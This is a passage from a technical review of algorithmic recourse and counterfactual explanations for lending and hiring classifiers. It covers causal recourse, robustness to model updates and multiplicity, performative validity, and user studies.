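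If the causal model is right, the solution never has a higher cost than a feasible action taken from a counterfactual, as long as that action works, because the search already includes that action among its candidates. The result doesn't cover counterfactual advice that fails. In Plečko and colleagues' example with α = 0.5, the causal advice requires twice the income increase of the counterfactual advice, because the smaller increase would not get the loan.

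### A test on German-Credit

To estimate the savings on real data, Karimi and colleagues used four features from German-Credit. Gender could not change, age could only rise, and applicants could choose the size of the loan. They could not choose the repayment period directly, but changing the loan size could change it. The researchers fitted the causal equations by linear regression.

One applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual made him six years older. The minimal intervention was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months, according to the fitted equations. The intervention required 42% less effort than the counterfactual, measured with each change divided by the feature's range.

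Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, counterfactual-based actions required on average 39% (± 24%) more effort than minimal interventions for a logistic regression, and 65% (± 8%) more for a decision tree.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The theorem already implies that minimal interventions take no more effort than counterfactual-based actions that work, so the test could only show how much effort they save. That amount depends on a formula that weighs years of waiting against a smaller loan, and on linear equations that nobody checked against what happens when applicants act. If a smaller loan didn't shorten the repayment period, the man might wait a year, apply again and get another refusal.

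An error in the causal equations can make the recommended change too small. Suppose the applicant in the loan example saves only 10% of any extra pay. The $10,000 raise then adds $1,000 to the balance, the score reaches $215,000, and the bank refuses the loan. The applicant would have needed a raise of about $16,667. The ordinary counterfactual's $25,000 raise would have worked even if the applicant saved none of it. The causal method recommends a smaller raise because it includes the expected increase in savings, so its advice can fail if that increase is smaller than expected.

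### Why data cannot settle the equations

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that if changing one feature affects others, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee recourse without the true causal equations. It constructs two causal models that give identical results in every survey and every experiment but different answers about what would have happened to a particular person.

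A simpler pair of models makes the same point. In model A, people's saving habits never change. In model B, a raise reverses them, so savers start spending and spenders start saving. In both models, half the population saves at every salary, so neither a survey nor an experiment that gave raises at random could distinguish them. But for an applicant who doesn't save now, model A predicts that a raise won't change the balance, while model B predicts that it will increase it. To tell the models apart, a researcher would have to observe the same person under the same circumstances both with and without the raise.

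Even the true equations may not be enough to compute a person's counterfactual. Abduction requires the person's data to determine their background factors, but sometimes several values of those factors fit the same data.

Karimi and colleagues offer two substitutes designed to succeed with high probability. Both assume a known causal graph and no hidden common causes, but neither requires knowing the equations.

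**Individual predictions.** This method assumes that background factors add normally distributed noise to each equation. It fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible curves, and so obtains a range of outcomes for each action. It accepts an action only if:

mean predicted probability − γ × standard deviation ≥ 0.5

A larger γ makes the advice more cautious.

One method predicts an action's effect by averaging it over people who match the applicant on the features that the action cannot influence. For a raise, these might include age and education. The method doesn't require assumptions about the form of the equations, but its predictions are less specific to the applicant.

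The researchers tested both in a simulated population of borrowers with seven features, inspired by German-Credit. They wrote the simulation's equations themselves, so they could check whether each recommendation worked. Costs in the table are percentages of the features' ranges.

| Source of the causal equations | Logistic regression: worked | Cost | Neural network: worked | Cost | Random forest: worked | Cost |
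|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 11.0 | 100% | 15.2 |
| Linear regression | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 11.0 | 94% | 15.6 |
| Kernel regression, which can fit curves | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 11.1 | 92% | 15.1 |
| Gaussian process, individual | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 11.7 | 100% | 16.3 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 12.0 | 100% | 17.9 |

For the logistic regression, recommendations from linearly fitted equations required slightly less effort than those from the true equations, but four out of five failed. The earlier German-Credit test also used linear fits, so some of the reduction in effort it found may come from actions that would not have worked. That failure rate doesn't carry over directly, because the two tests used different features and equations.

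The Gaussian process avoided these failures, and its recommendations had a cost 14% higher than those from the true equations. However, it assumes that noise is added to the rest of the equation. In a smaller simulation where this assumption was false, 95% of its recommendations worked, compared with 100% for the method that averages over similar people.

### People who change and graphs that nobody knows

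The three steps keep a person's background factors fixed, but these may change in the months before a real person returns to the bank. In an example from Plečko and colleagues, a student fails an exam, attends office hours and retakes the exam two weeks later. The student's ability is much the same, but sleep and stress may differ. In the loan example, a $3,000 car repair would lower U from $2,500 to −$500. After the $10,000 raise, the balance would be $25,000 again, and the score would be only $210,000.

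Plečko and colleagues therefore treat the two attempts as related but not identical. If they have only ordinary data, they assume that a person's results before and after the action are linked by a statistical form called Frank's copula. If they also have records of the same people before and after acting, they can estimate the strength of the link and test whether the assumed form fits. If it doesn't, another of their algorithms learns the effects from the paired records without assuming that form.

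This partly avoids the impossibility result. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person under the same circumstances, but a lender can observe what happens when that person acts and applies again, which is what recourse concerns. The lender would first have to collect records of these outcomes, and people who follow advice may differ from those who don't.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) criticises causal recourse for ignoring how long effects take. The loan equation adds $3,000 to the balance as soon as the salary rises by $10,000, but someone who saves 30% of that raise needs a year to save that much.

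The causal graph may also be uncertain, because ordinary data often fit several graphs equally well, with some arrows pointing in opposite directions. Suppose the data can't show whether higher salaries raise savings or savings raise salaries, perhaps because people with savings can hold out for a better job. If savings raise salaries, a $10,000 raise leaves the balance unchanged and the bank refuses. Adding $5,000 to the balance is safer because it works under either graph, though it is a larger scaled change (0.76 instead of 0.5). It is also the original nearest counterfactual under the MAD-scaled distance.

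Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, search for such actions automatically. Their strict method looks for the least demanding action that works under every candidate graph. Sometimes no such action exists, so a relaxed version requires the action to work under only a chosen share of the graphs, which users can weight by plausibility. In an example designed to be difficult, with 20 candidate graphs and 100 people, the relaxed method found actions for all 100 when the required share was 60%, for 95 at 80%, and for 38 at 90%.

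Relaxing the requirement produces recommendations for more people, but those recommendations fail more often. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people, the number who received a recommendation rose from 341 to 436, while the number whose recommendation worked fell from 251 to 184. The share of recommendations that failed rose from 26% to 58%. The failures under the strict requirement probably came from errors in the fitted equations, which agreement between graphs can't remove.

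Li and colleagues take the list of candidate graphs as given. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models how advice changes both people's features and the outcome a lender predicts, but it still assumes a known causal model and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

### Auditing a decision without a causal model

Causal models are hard to obtain, but some uses of counterfactuals don't require one. Wachter and colleagues defended their method as a way to look for errors in a person's data, and Karimi and colleagues agree that ordinary counterfactuals are useful for audits.

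König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, also separate contesting a decision from planning an action. The counterfactuals that changed the law students' race were useless as advice, but they showed that the network relied on race. Nobody had to act on them, so it didn't matter how changing race would affect other features.

This argument holds for questions about which inputs a decision depends on, but it does not cover every question about discrimination. Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes but not race, and race affects where people live. Changing only the applicant's race would not change the decision, but if the applicant had been of another race, they might have lived elsewhere and got the loan. Working out whether they would have got it requires a model of how race affects the other features. Karimi and colleagues note that fairness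 researchers have also called for such causal analysis.

### Getting accepted and becoming able to repay

Even a perfect causal model of the features can produce advice that helps an applicant get a loan but not repay it. Suppose the bank uses the balance because careful people both save and repay, but having money in the account doesn't itself make anyone more likely to repay. The applicant borrows $5,000 from a relative the day before applying and returns it the day after. The score reaches $225,000 and the bank grants the loan, but the applicant is no more likely to repay it than before.

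König and colleagues call a favourable decision *acceptance* and a favourable change in the real outcome *improvement*. They illustrate the difference with a simulated hospital that admits visitors if a model predicts they don't have Covid. The model admits everyone without symptoms. Causal recourse recommends cough drops because their cost is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for vaccination. Cough drops hide the symptoms without curing anyone, so the model's accuracy for people who follow the advice falls from about 95% to about 5%.

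Their alternative replaces the condition on the decision with one on the outcome:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to the probability of a good outcome after action a being at least γ

An action can meet this condition only by influencing causes of the outcome. It also leads to acceptance if the model remains accurate after people act. Let t be the decision threshold and η the probability of acceptance. An accurate model's average score for people who act is γ. Scores are at most 1 for those it accepts and at most t for those it refuses, so:

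γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which gives η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of these people get a favourable decision.

König and colleagues compared the approaches in simulations with known causal equations. In the table, both causal methods predict effects for the individual, with a target confidence of 95%.

| Simulation | Advice | Accepted | Improved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
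| Every feature causes the outcome | Ordinary counterfactual | 100% | 41% | 3.08 |
| | Causal recourse | 100% | 49% | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 100% | 95% | 4.08 |
| Programming skill | Ordinary counterfactual | 100% | 0% | 1.34 |
| | Causal recourse | 100% | 0% | 0.11 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | Ordinary counterfactual | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| | Causal recourse | 100% | 0% | 0.54 |
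| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

In the programming simulation, an employer predicts skill partly from activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended that applicants polish their GitHub profiles, for example by recording more changes to their code. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. Causal recourse required the least effort from applicants because it was better at finding easy ways to raise the score. Knowing how features affect each other does not prevent gaming if the causal model leaves out the outcome, which here is skill.

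When every feature causes the outcome, gaming is impossible, yet only about half the people improved under the first two methods. Both methods stop near the decision boundary, where an accurate model predicts about a 50% chance of a good outcome. An applicant who makes only the smallest changes needed to get a loan may therefore have an even chance of defaulting on it.

The researchers' own formula assigns a cost of 5 to each unit of experience or education and 0.0001 to each extra code change. The hundredfold difference in the programming simulation largely reflects those numbers.

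Smith (2023), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanations Using Pearl's Counterfactual Method*, found a similar gap for DiCE. Smith simulated students' results and checked 30 DiCE counterfactuals by hand, using abduction, action and prediction. In ten cases, the change DiCE proposed reversed the classifier's prediction but not the simulated result. Five of these came from a simulation in which one grade had no effect on the result, and DiCE changed that grade in all five. The sample is small, and some of the ten cases may be ordinary prediction errors, such as one where the simulated result was 79.08 and the cut-off was 79.07.

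König and colleagues argue that advice should always aim at improvement. If a lender promises to honour advice that doesn't improve repayment, it commits itself to decisions it expects to be wrong. If it makes no promise, applicants may spend effort on changes that a refitted model no longer rewards. Applicants have to do more to follow advice that aims at improvement, however. König and colleagues also accept that gaming may be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose.

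A lender could also change the model so that gaming it is less effective, for instance by using the average balance over a year, which a one-day loan would barely affect. König and colleagues warn that relying less on features that people can manipulate may make predictions less accurate. Their method avoids that loss but requires more causal knowledge than ordinary causal recourse, because the lender has to know what makes people repay as well as how applicants' features affect one another.

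## Stress tests: unsupported regions, small errors and retrained models

Most counterfactuals lie close to the decision boundary, where a small change can reverse the decision. The model may accept the proposed profile only by accident, the applicant may not follow the advice exactly, or the lender may update the model before the applicant returns.

### Counterfactuals that no training case supports

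A classifier assigns a class to every possible profile, including profiles unlike anything in its training data. Suppose a random forest refuses applicants with less than $30,000 in the bank, but a quirk in a few trees makes it accept balances between $26,000 and $26,200. For someone with $25,000, the nearest counterfactual is then a balance of about $26,000. If no customer in the data had a balance in that range and repaid, this counterfactual has no basis in past cases.

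*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, by the researchers who developed Growing Spheres, calls such a counterfactual unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. In the example, every path out of the pocket crosses the boundary.

A program that can only query the model cannot check every point on a path, so the test uses small steps:

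1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly puts in the desired class, and sample many random points within that distance of the input.
2. Keep the points in the desired class, and link any two that are less than a small distance ε apart.
3. Count a point as justified if a chain of links connects it to the training case.
4. For the remaining groups of points, sample farther out, towards the next training cases. A group that stops growing before it reaches one is unjustified.

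The researchers also tested Growing Spheres on high-risk inputs, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

| Data and model | Inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Growing Spheres' results that were justified, high-risk inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63% |
| Half-moons (artificial data), random forest | 37% | 67% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84% |
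| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 93% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 94% |

Unjustified pockets were common, but Growing Spheres often avoided them. On the recidivism data, 81% of inputs had one nearby, but only 6% of the counterfactuals Growing Spheres produced for high-risk inputs were unjustified. Two other methods did at least as well on every dataset, possibly because they accept counterfactuals farther from the input. The test did not include Wachter's method or DiCE.

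A logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because the profiles it accepts form one connected region. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of plausibility. Under the bank's linear rule, a profile with a negative salary and a very large balance would count as justified, since a path through accepted profiles connects it to a real customer. CARLA's yNN measure can also miss implausible profiles, because it ignores distance.

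### The same search as an attack

Pawelczyk and colleagues worked out when a search for counterfactuals and a search for adversarial examples give the same answer. They assume that the score is linear near the input, with weights w, and they use squared straight-line distance. With λ multiplying the distance term, Wachter's method then changes the input by:

δ = (s − f(x)) w / (‖w‖² + λ)

Here s is the target score. DeepFool, a well-known attack, uses the step −f(x) w / ‖w‖². If the target is the decision boundary, where the score is 0, both changes point in the same direction, and their lengths converge as λ approaches 0. The paper gives a different value of λ for an exact match, but its formula produces a match only in this limit.

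In the loan example, DeepFool's step leads exactly to the nearest counterfactual under straight-line distance.

Using neural networks trained on the COMPAS and Adult data, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked features by how much Wachter's method and two gradient-based attacks changed them. The average rank correlation between Wachter's method and the attacks was between 0.92 and 0.97. However, these tests used straight-line distance. Under Wachter's preferred L1 distance, the counterfactual for the loan applicant changes only the balance, while DeepFool changes both features, so the original method resembles the attack less closely.

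An attacker wants to change the model's decision while the correct answer stays the same. An applicant hopes that the change is a real reason for a different decision, but the mathematics is the same for both aims. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also consider the procedures formally equivalent and say the difference lies in semantics, or what the changes represent. For example, the supposed 8s that Growing Spheres made from 9s worked better as attacks than as explanations, while an extra $5,000 in savings is at least something a bank might care about. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who hand out counterfactuals are tricking their own models.

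### Small errors in carrying out the advice

Someone who needs a $500 raise may get $505 or $499.95. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, calculate how often such errors undo the advice. Suppose the errors in each feature are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the score is linear. If the proposed profile scores s above the threshold, then:

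chance of refusal = 1 − Φ(s / (σ‖w‖))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A profile exactly on the boundary has s = 0, so it fails half the time, however small the errors are.

In the loan example, if the errors in salary and balance each have a standard deviation of $500, the score has a standard deviation of 500 × √26, or about $2,550. To reduce the chance of refusal to 10%, the applicant needs a margin of about 1.28 standard deviations, or $3,267, which means aiming for a balance of $30,653.

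The table's values are calculated by applying the formula to results from the earlier loan examples, rather than measured. The row for DiCE uses its hinge margin and again assumes that the logit rises by 1 for every $10,000 of score.

| Method | Proposed balance | Margin in the score | Chance of refusal with $500 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter, aimed exactly at the threshold | $30,000 | $0 | 50% |
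| Growing Spheres, one run | $30,050 | $250 | 46% |
| DiCE, gradient version | $32,000 | $10,000 | Below 0.01% |

The applicant has to save another $2,000 for DiCE's safety margin, which shrinks as the model gets steeper. If the logit rose by 1 for every $1,000, the margin would be only $1,000 and the chance of refusal would be 35%. Growing Spheres has no planned margin, so its safety depends on how far a random draw lands past the decision boundary.

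Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues developed PROBE, which lets the applicant choose an acceptable chance of refusal. It adds a penalty to Wachter's objective whenever the calculated chance exceeds that limit. They report that its recommendations required about a third as much change as those from two methods that guard against the worst case. For non-linear models, PROBE calculates the chance of refusal using a linear approximation, so the true chance may differ.

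*DiCE-Extended* (Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz, 2025) instead adds a term to DiCE's objective that rewards counterfactuals for staying similar after a small disturbance. The evidence for this term is weak, since varying its weight from 0 to 1 changed the measured robustness by only about 0.0003.

### Similar people, opposite advice

A small difference between two applicants can also produce very different advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models no method can avoid this without leaving someone with useless advice. They treat an explanation as an arrow that shows which way to change the features, and they define two properties:

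- **Recourse sensitivity:** if a person can get a good enough result by moving at most a distance δ, the arrow points towards a profile that achieves it.
- **Robustness:** the arrow changes continuously, so a tiny difference between two people never makes it jump.

The conflict appears even with a single feature. Suppose a lender grants only loans of at most 12 months or at least 36 months, and applicants can change their requested term by up to 14 months.

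| Requested term | Changes that lead to approval |
|---|---|
| More than 12 but less than 22 months | Shorten only |
| 22 to 26 months | Shorten or lengthen |
| More than 26 but less than 36 months | Lengthen only |

The arrow must be negative below 22 months and positive above 26. If it changes continuously, it has to be zero somewhere in between, and an applicant at that point learns nothing about how to get the loan, even though both directions would work. Otherwise it has to jump, as the nearest counterfactual does at 24 months. A person who requests 23.9 months is advised to shorten the term to 12, while one who requests 24.1 is advised to lengthen it to 36.

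The theorem generalises this picture. Under mild assumptions, there is at least one continuous model for which no explanation method has both properties. The theorem assumes that a person's benefit depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and that some change in output is good enough but leaving it unchanged is not. It also assumes that the space of profiles contains a straight line longer than δ along which people may move. The result covers unrestricted changes, limits on how many features a person changes, and limits on the direction of change.

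Many models avoid the conflict. If the score is continuous and the accepted profiles form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, the nearest counterfactual under straight-line distance is unique and changes continuously with the applicant's profile. The bank's linear rule meets this condition, but the lender's rule with two ranges of loan terms does not. Fokkema and colleagues expect conflicts for most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks. Exact ties between nearest counterfactuals are rare, but for anyone close to a tie, a slightly different profile would lead to very different advice.

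Fokkema and colleagues would rather give up robustness than recourse. They suggest returning a set of options, so that each of the two applicants near 24 months would see both "shorten" and "lengthen". DiCE returns sets, but its search does not guarantee that similar people get the same options. Fokkema and colleagues also cite research showing that developers can build models that exploit unstable explanation methods to conceal bias.

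### When the lender updates the model

Suppose the bank raises its threshold by $1,000, to $226,000, while the applicant is saving. A balance of $30,000 now fails because it gives a score of $225,000, but a balance of $30,200 gives $226,000 and passes. Of the three results in the earlier table, only DiCE's $32,000 would still pass.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured such failures with real data. They trained a model on an older dataset, generated counterfactuals with Wachter's method, retrained the same type of model on newer or different data, and counted how many counterfactuals received an unfavorable prediction from the new model. The bail data came from 1978 and 1980, the student data from Jordan and Kuwait, and the credit data from the original and corrected versions of German-Credit.

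| Model | Bail, two years later | Students, another country | Credit, corrected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% failed | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76% | 37% |
| XGBoost | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | No counterfactuals found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

Almost all the counterfactuals for the bail logistic regression failed after retraining, even though the model was 94% accurate before and 95% after. The results for linear models are probably so extreme because the counterfactuals lie just past the same boundary. If the boundary moves away from the refused applicants, nearly all the counterfactuals fail, and if it moves towards them, nearly all survive. The student figures are rough because each country's dataset had fewer than 130 students.

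Rawal and colleagues also prove that, on average, closer counterfactuals are more likely to fail. Their proof assumes that any extra distance takes the person further past the boundary, which is not always true. In the loan example, the $25,000 raise is a larger scaled change than the extra $5,000 in the bank, but both put the applicant exactly on the boundary, so both fail when the threshold rises. A margin past the boundary protects the applicant, but a larger change does not necessarily provide one.

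*Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) cites evidence that counterfactuals can fail even when a developer retrains a model without new data, either by using different random starting weights or by leaving out a single training case.

### ROAR: planning for the worst nearby model

ROAR, which Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) present in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, looks for a counterfactual that a whole range of future models would accept. For a linear model with weights w, it minimises:

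max over Δw of loss(f with weights w + Δw, at x′) + λ × cost(x, x′)

The maximum is over all changes Δw up to a chosen size, and the loss is high when the changed model gives x′ the unfavorable outcome. The program finds the change that most increases the loss for the current candidate, moves the candidate a small step to reduce both that loss and the candidate's cost, and repeats.

Suppose the weights on salary and balance, originally 1 and 5, could each fall by up to 0.02. With both weights at their lowest, an applicant with a balance of $30,000 would score 0.98 × 75,000 + 4.98 × 30,000 = $222,900 and be refused the loan. The applicant needs a balance of about $30,422 to qualify under every model in the range.

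Upadhyay and colleagues compared ROAR with Wachter's method on three data shifts: the correction to German-Credit, small-business loans from different periods, and students from two Portuguese schools. The table gives the average L1 distance and the share of recommendations that the new model accepted.

| Change and model | Wachter: distance | Wachter: still valid | ROAR: distance | ROAR: still valid |
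|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, logistic regression | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Correction, neural network | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 72% |
| Time, logistic regression | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Time, neural network | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 97% |
| School, logistic regression | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |
| School, neural network | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 97% |

In most settings, ROAR's recommendations survived retraining much more often than Wachter's but required 1.3 to 3.3 times as much change. For the logistic regression on business loans, however, ROAR's average distance was smaller than Wachter's. A robust counterfactual can't be closer than the nearest one, so Wachter's search must have stopped well before reaching the nearest counterfactual. Ustun and colleagues' solver confirms this with an average distance of 1.50, though only 16% of its recommendations survived.

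For neural networks, ROAR uses a linear approximation of the network around each person's data. This probably explains why only 78% of its recommendations on the credit data received a favorable prediction from the original network.

The two studies also report different failure rates for the same correction to German-Credit. With logistic regression, Rawal and colleagues found that 4% of Wachter's counterfactuals failed, while Upadhyay and colleagues found 46%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Failure rates therefore depend heavily on how researchers train the models and run the search, and neither figure reliably predicts the rate for a particular lender.

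### Equally accurate models that disagree

Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but produce different decisions for some individuals, which is called predictive multiplicity. Suppose a second model is as accurate as the bank's and approves loans when salary + 4 × balance reaches $200,000. The applicant with a balance of $30,000 would score $195,000 and be refused. A balance of $31,250 would be enough for approval under both models.

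*On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) compared methods that look for the smallest change with methods that keep counterfactuals near real data. The methods that stayed near real data required larger changes under the original model, but their counterfactuals were more likely to work under other models.

Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, attribute this to the gap between classes. Few cases lie there, so the data barely constrain the boundary, and equally good models place it differently. The nearest counterfactual usually lands in this gap.

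Their generator, DensityFlow, moves counterfactuals towards regions where real cases are common, which makes alternative models more likely to agree on them but does not guarantee it. It trains a classifier on the real classes plus an extra class of uniform random noise. Profiles that the classifier easily distinguishes from noise lie in these dense regions. In the ideal case, the desired class's raw score minus the noise class's raw score equals the logarithm of the density of real cases in the desired class, plus a constant. The generator follows the gradient of this difference while keeping the total change small. Tan and colleagues report that its counterfactuals satisfied more of the alternative models than those of competing methods, and that it needed fewer queries.

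ROAR may miss the worst model within the permitted range because its search can stop at a local maximum, as described in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024). *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) keeps ROAR's definition of robustness but aims for the optimal solution. It also describes provably robust algorithms that approximate the set of near-equally accurate models by an ellipsoid in the space of model weights. For a linear score, a simple formula gives the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid assigns to a profile, so a program can check infinitely many models at once. The guarantee does not cover a future model outside the ellipsoid.

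### When following the advice changes the model

Advice can cause the model updates that robust methods usually treat as outside events. Suppose a bank lends to people with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Of 100 applicants who have saved $30,000, 60 will repay. Another 100 follow the bank's advice by borrowing from relatives to reach the same balance, and only 30 of them will repay. A model refitted on all 200 estimates a 45% chance of repayment for this profile, so the bank refuses everyone who has it, including the people who saved.

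König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. They call a recourse method performatively valid if the best refitted model still accepts everyone whom the original model would have accepted after following the advice. This must hold regardless of what share of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice.

They prove that validity is guaranteed if knowing which advice a person followed doesn't help predict the outcome once the person's new features are known. In the bank example, it helps a lot, because a borrowed balance predicts repayment less well than a saved one.

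Without hidden common causes, this condition can fail in only two ways. The advice may recommend changing an effect of the outcome, as when job applicants inflate their GitHub activity without becoming better programmers. Or the advice may depend on such an effect, even if it recommends changing only a real cause.

König and colleagues show the second problem with an invented employer. Half the applicants have a degree, and each has a hidden level of autonomy spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.45, and people without one need more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among the others only the qualified are. The calculation runs as follows:

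1. The employer sees degrees and GitHub activity, and accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. It accepts people with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and refuses people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.
2. Everyone it refuses has an autonomy of at most 0.55. If they all get a degree, only those above 0.45 become qualified, which is 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%.
3. The employer refits the model on a mixture in which 20% of the data come from these new graduates. Among all the people with a degree, the qualified share is now about 43%, so the model refuses them all.

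The degree helps people qualify, but advising them to get one is self-defeating. The refusals carried information about low autonomy, and the applicants' features no longer contained that information once they had degrees.

This doesn't happen if the hidden causes take new, independent values before the person reapplies. If the hidden causes stay the same, it still doesn't happen under some common forms of causal equation, such as linear equations with added noise. In these settings, advice that doesn't change effects is performatively valid. This result covers improvement-focused recourse, which targets the real outcome, but not ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse, which may recommend changing effects.

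König and colleagues tested the methods in five simulations and on college admissions data. A third of the data for refitting came from people who had followed advice. On the admissions data, the acceptance rate for those who followed counterfactuals or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% after refitting. The rate for improvement-focused recourse did not change in any setting. These tests show how severe the problem can be, but not how common it is, because the researchers deliberately made it easier to change effects than causes.

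A safety margin gives little protection here. If the bank advises everyone to reach $30,200 and many borrow the money, that balance also becomes a poor sign of repayment. Once the refitted model gives the balance no weight, extra savings will not get the applicant the loan.

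## Studies of people and of lending practice

A program can calculate validity, distance and sparsity without anyone reading the advice. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* and found that the developers of only 25 had tested them on people. The developers of only seven had compared their method with another in such a test. The abstract gives the share with user tests as 21%, probably because 25 is 21% of the 117 papers the survey covers.

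In these tests, counterfactuals typically improved people's performance or their opinion of a system, compared with no explanation. Keane and colleagues criticise many user studies in the field for small samples and poor statistics.

Studies of people have found little evidence that the sparsest counterfactual is the best. In studies at the University of Ulm, people rated counterfactuals with two or three changed features much more highly than those with one. Wachter and colleagues' distance measure favours changing a single feature, so it may produce explanations that people like less. The ratings don't show which kind is easier to follow.

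### Nearest and plausible counterfactuals in a game

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether people learn more about a model from nearest counterfactuals or from plausible ones. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a game about feeding aliens in a zoo. In each of 12 rounds, players chose up to six leaves from each of five plants. The group of aliens grew after a good meal and shrank after a bad one.

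Players had to discover the rule for themselves. More of plant 2 made the aliens multiply faster, but only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. After every second round, players saw counterfactuals for their last two meals. One group saw the nearest meal that would have worked better. The other saw only meals from the model's training data, which the study defined as plausible.

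The nearest group did better than the plausible group, though the researchers had expected the plausible group to learn more. After they excluded careless players, 40 people remained in the nearest group and 34 in the plausible group. The nearest group had significantly more aliens in the last two rounds, by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations.

The groups did not differ in how quickly they decided or how useful they found the feedback. They also did not differ significantly in how well they identified the plants that mattered, although only the plausible group did better than chance, with 3.2 of five answers correct compared with 2.9 in the nearest group. Nearest counterfactuals therefore helped people choose better meals, without clear evidence that these people understood the rule better.

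Kuhl and colleagues suggest that small changes may be easier to take in, or that narrowly missing a better result may motivate people. They also note that players didn't know what aliens normally eat, so a typical meal could not seem more plausible to them than any other. Loan applicants do know something about ordinary salaries and savings. They also can't change their own salary or savings with a click and see the result seconds later, so the experiment is weak evidence about advice that takes months to follow.

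Earlier evidence on whether counterfactuals help at all is hard to interpret. Kuhl and colleagues report that people in a 2009 experiment by Lim and colleagues did no better with what-if explanations than with none, but Keane and colleagues describe the same experiment as showing an improvement.

### Altered profiles and explicit actions

Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, asked whether people prefer explanations that recommend an action. They wrote 15 scenarios based on LendingClub records, nine with refusals and six with approvals. In one, a model refuses a $12,500 loan to a man named Evan, who earns $30,000 and would have needed more than $42,000. For each scenario, participants ranked three explanations:

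- the counterfactual alone
- the counterfactual with a general kind of action, such as reducing total debt
- the counterfactual with a specific action, such as paying off a car loan.

The 54 participants gave 810 rankings. The specific action came first in 49% of them, the general action in 26% and the counterfactual alone in 25%. The counterfactual alone came last in 52%.

Preferences also depended on the scenario. Many participants found it condescending or impolite to tell Evan to change jobs or find a second one. Three of the four scenarios in which people most often chose the counterfactual alone were approvals, while all four in which they chose it least often were refusals. Advice on what to do may therefore be most welcome after a refusal, though Singh and colleagues consider 15 scenarios too few to be sure.

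The participants played loan officers choosing what to tell a customer. Their rankings show which message they would send, but not whether a customer would like it or could act on it. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, with help from financial advice websites, so the study doesn't show that a program can generate suitable actions.

### Distance and the advice people accept

Recourse generators minimise distance on the assumption that people accept and act on the smallest change. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 participants. They found no correlation between a recourse's distance and whether people accepted it, although willingness to act was highest at the smallest distance. The nearest counterfactual may therefore motivate people more, though willingness is a stated intention rather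 than an action. A method with a lower average distance won't necessarily give advice that more people accept.

One possible reason is that distance formulas don't measure what people find difficult. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), human annotators played the parts of 100 invented people from the Adult-Income data, each with set preferences about which features to change. They judged 60% of the recommendations from the paper's own method to be reasonable, compared with 33% of those from Ustun and colleagues' solver. Because the people were invented, this is weak evidence about what real applicants would accept.

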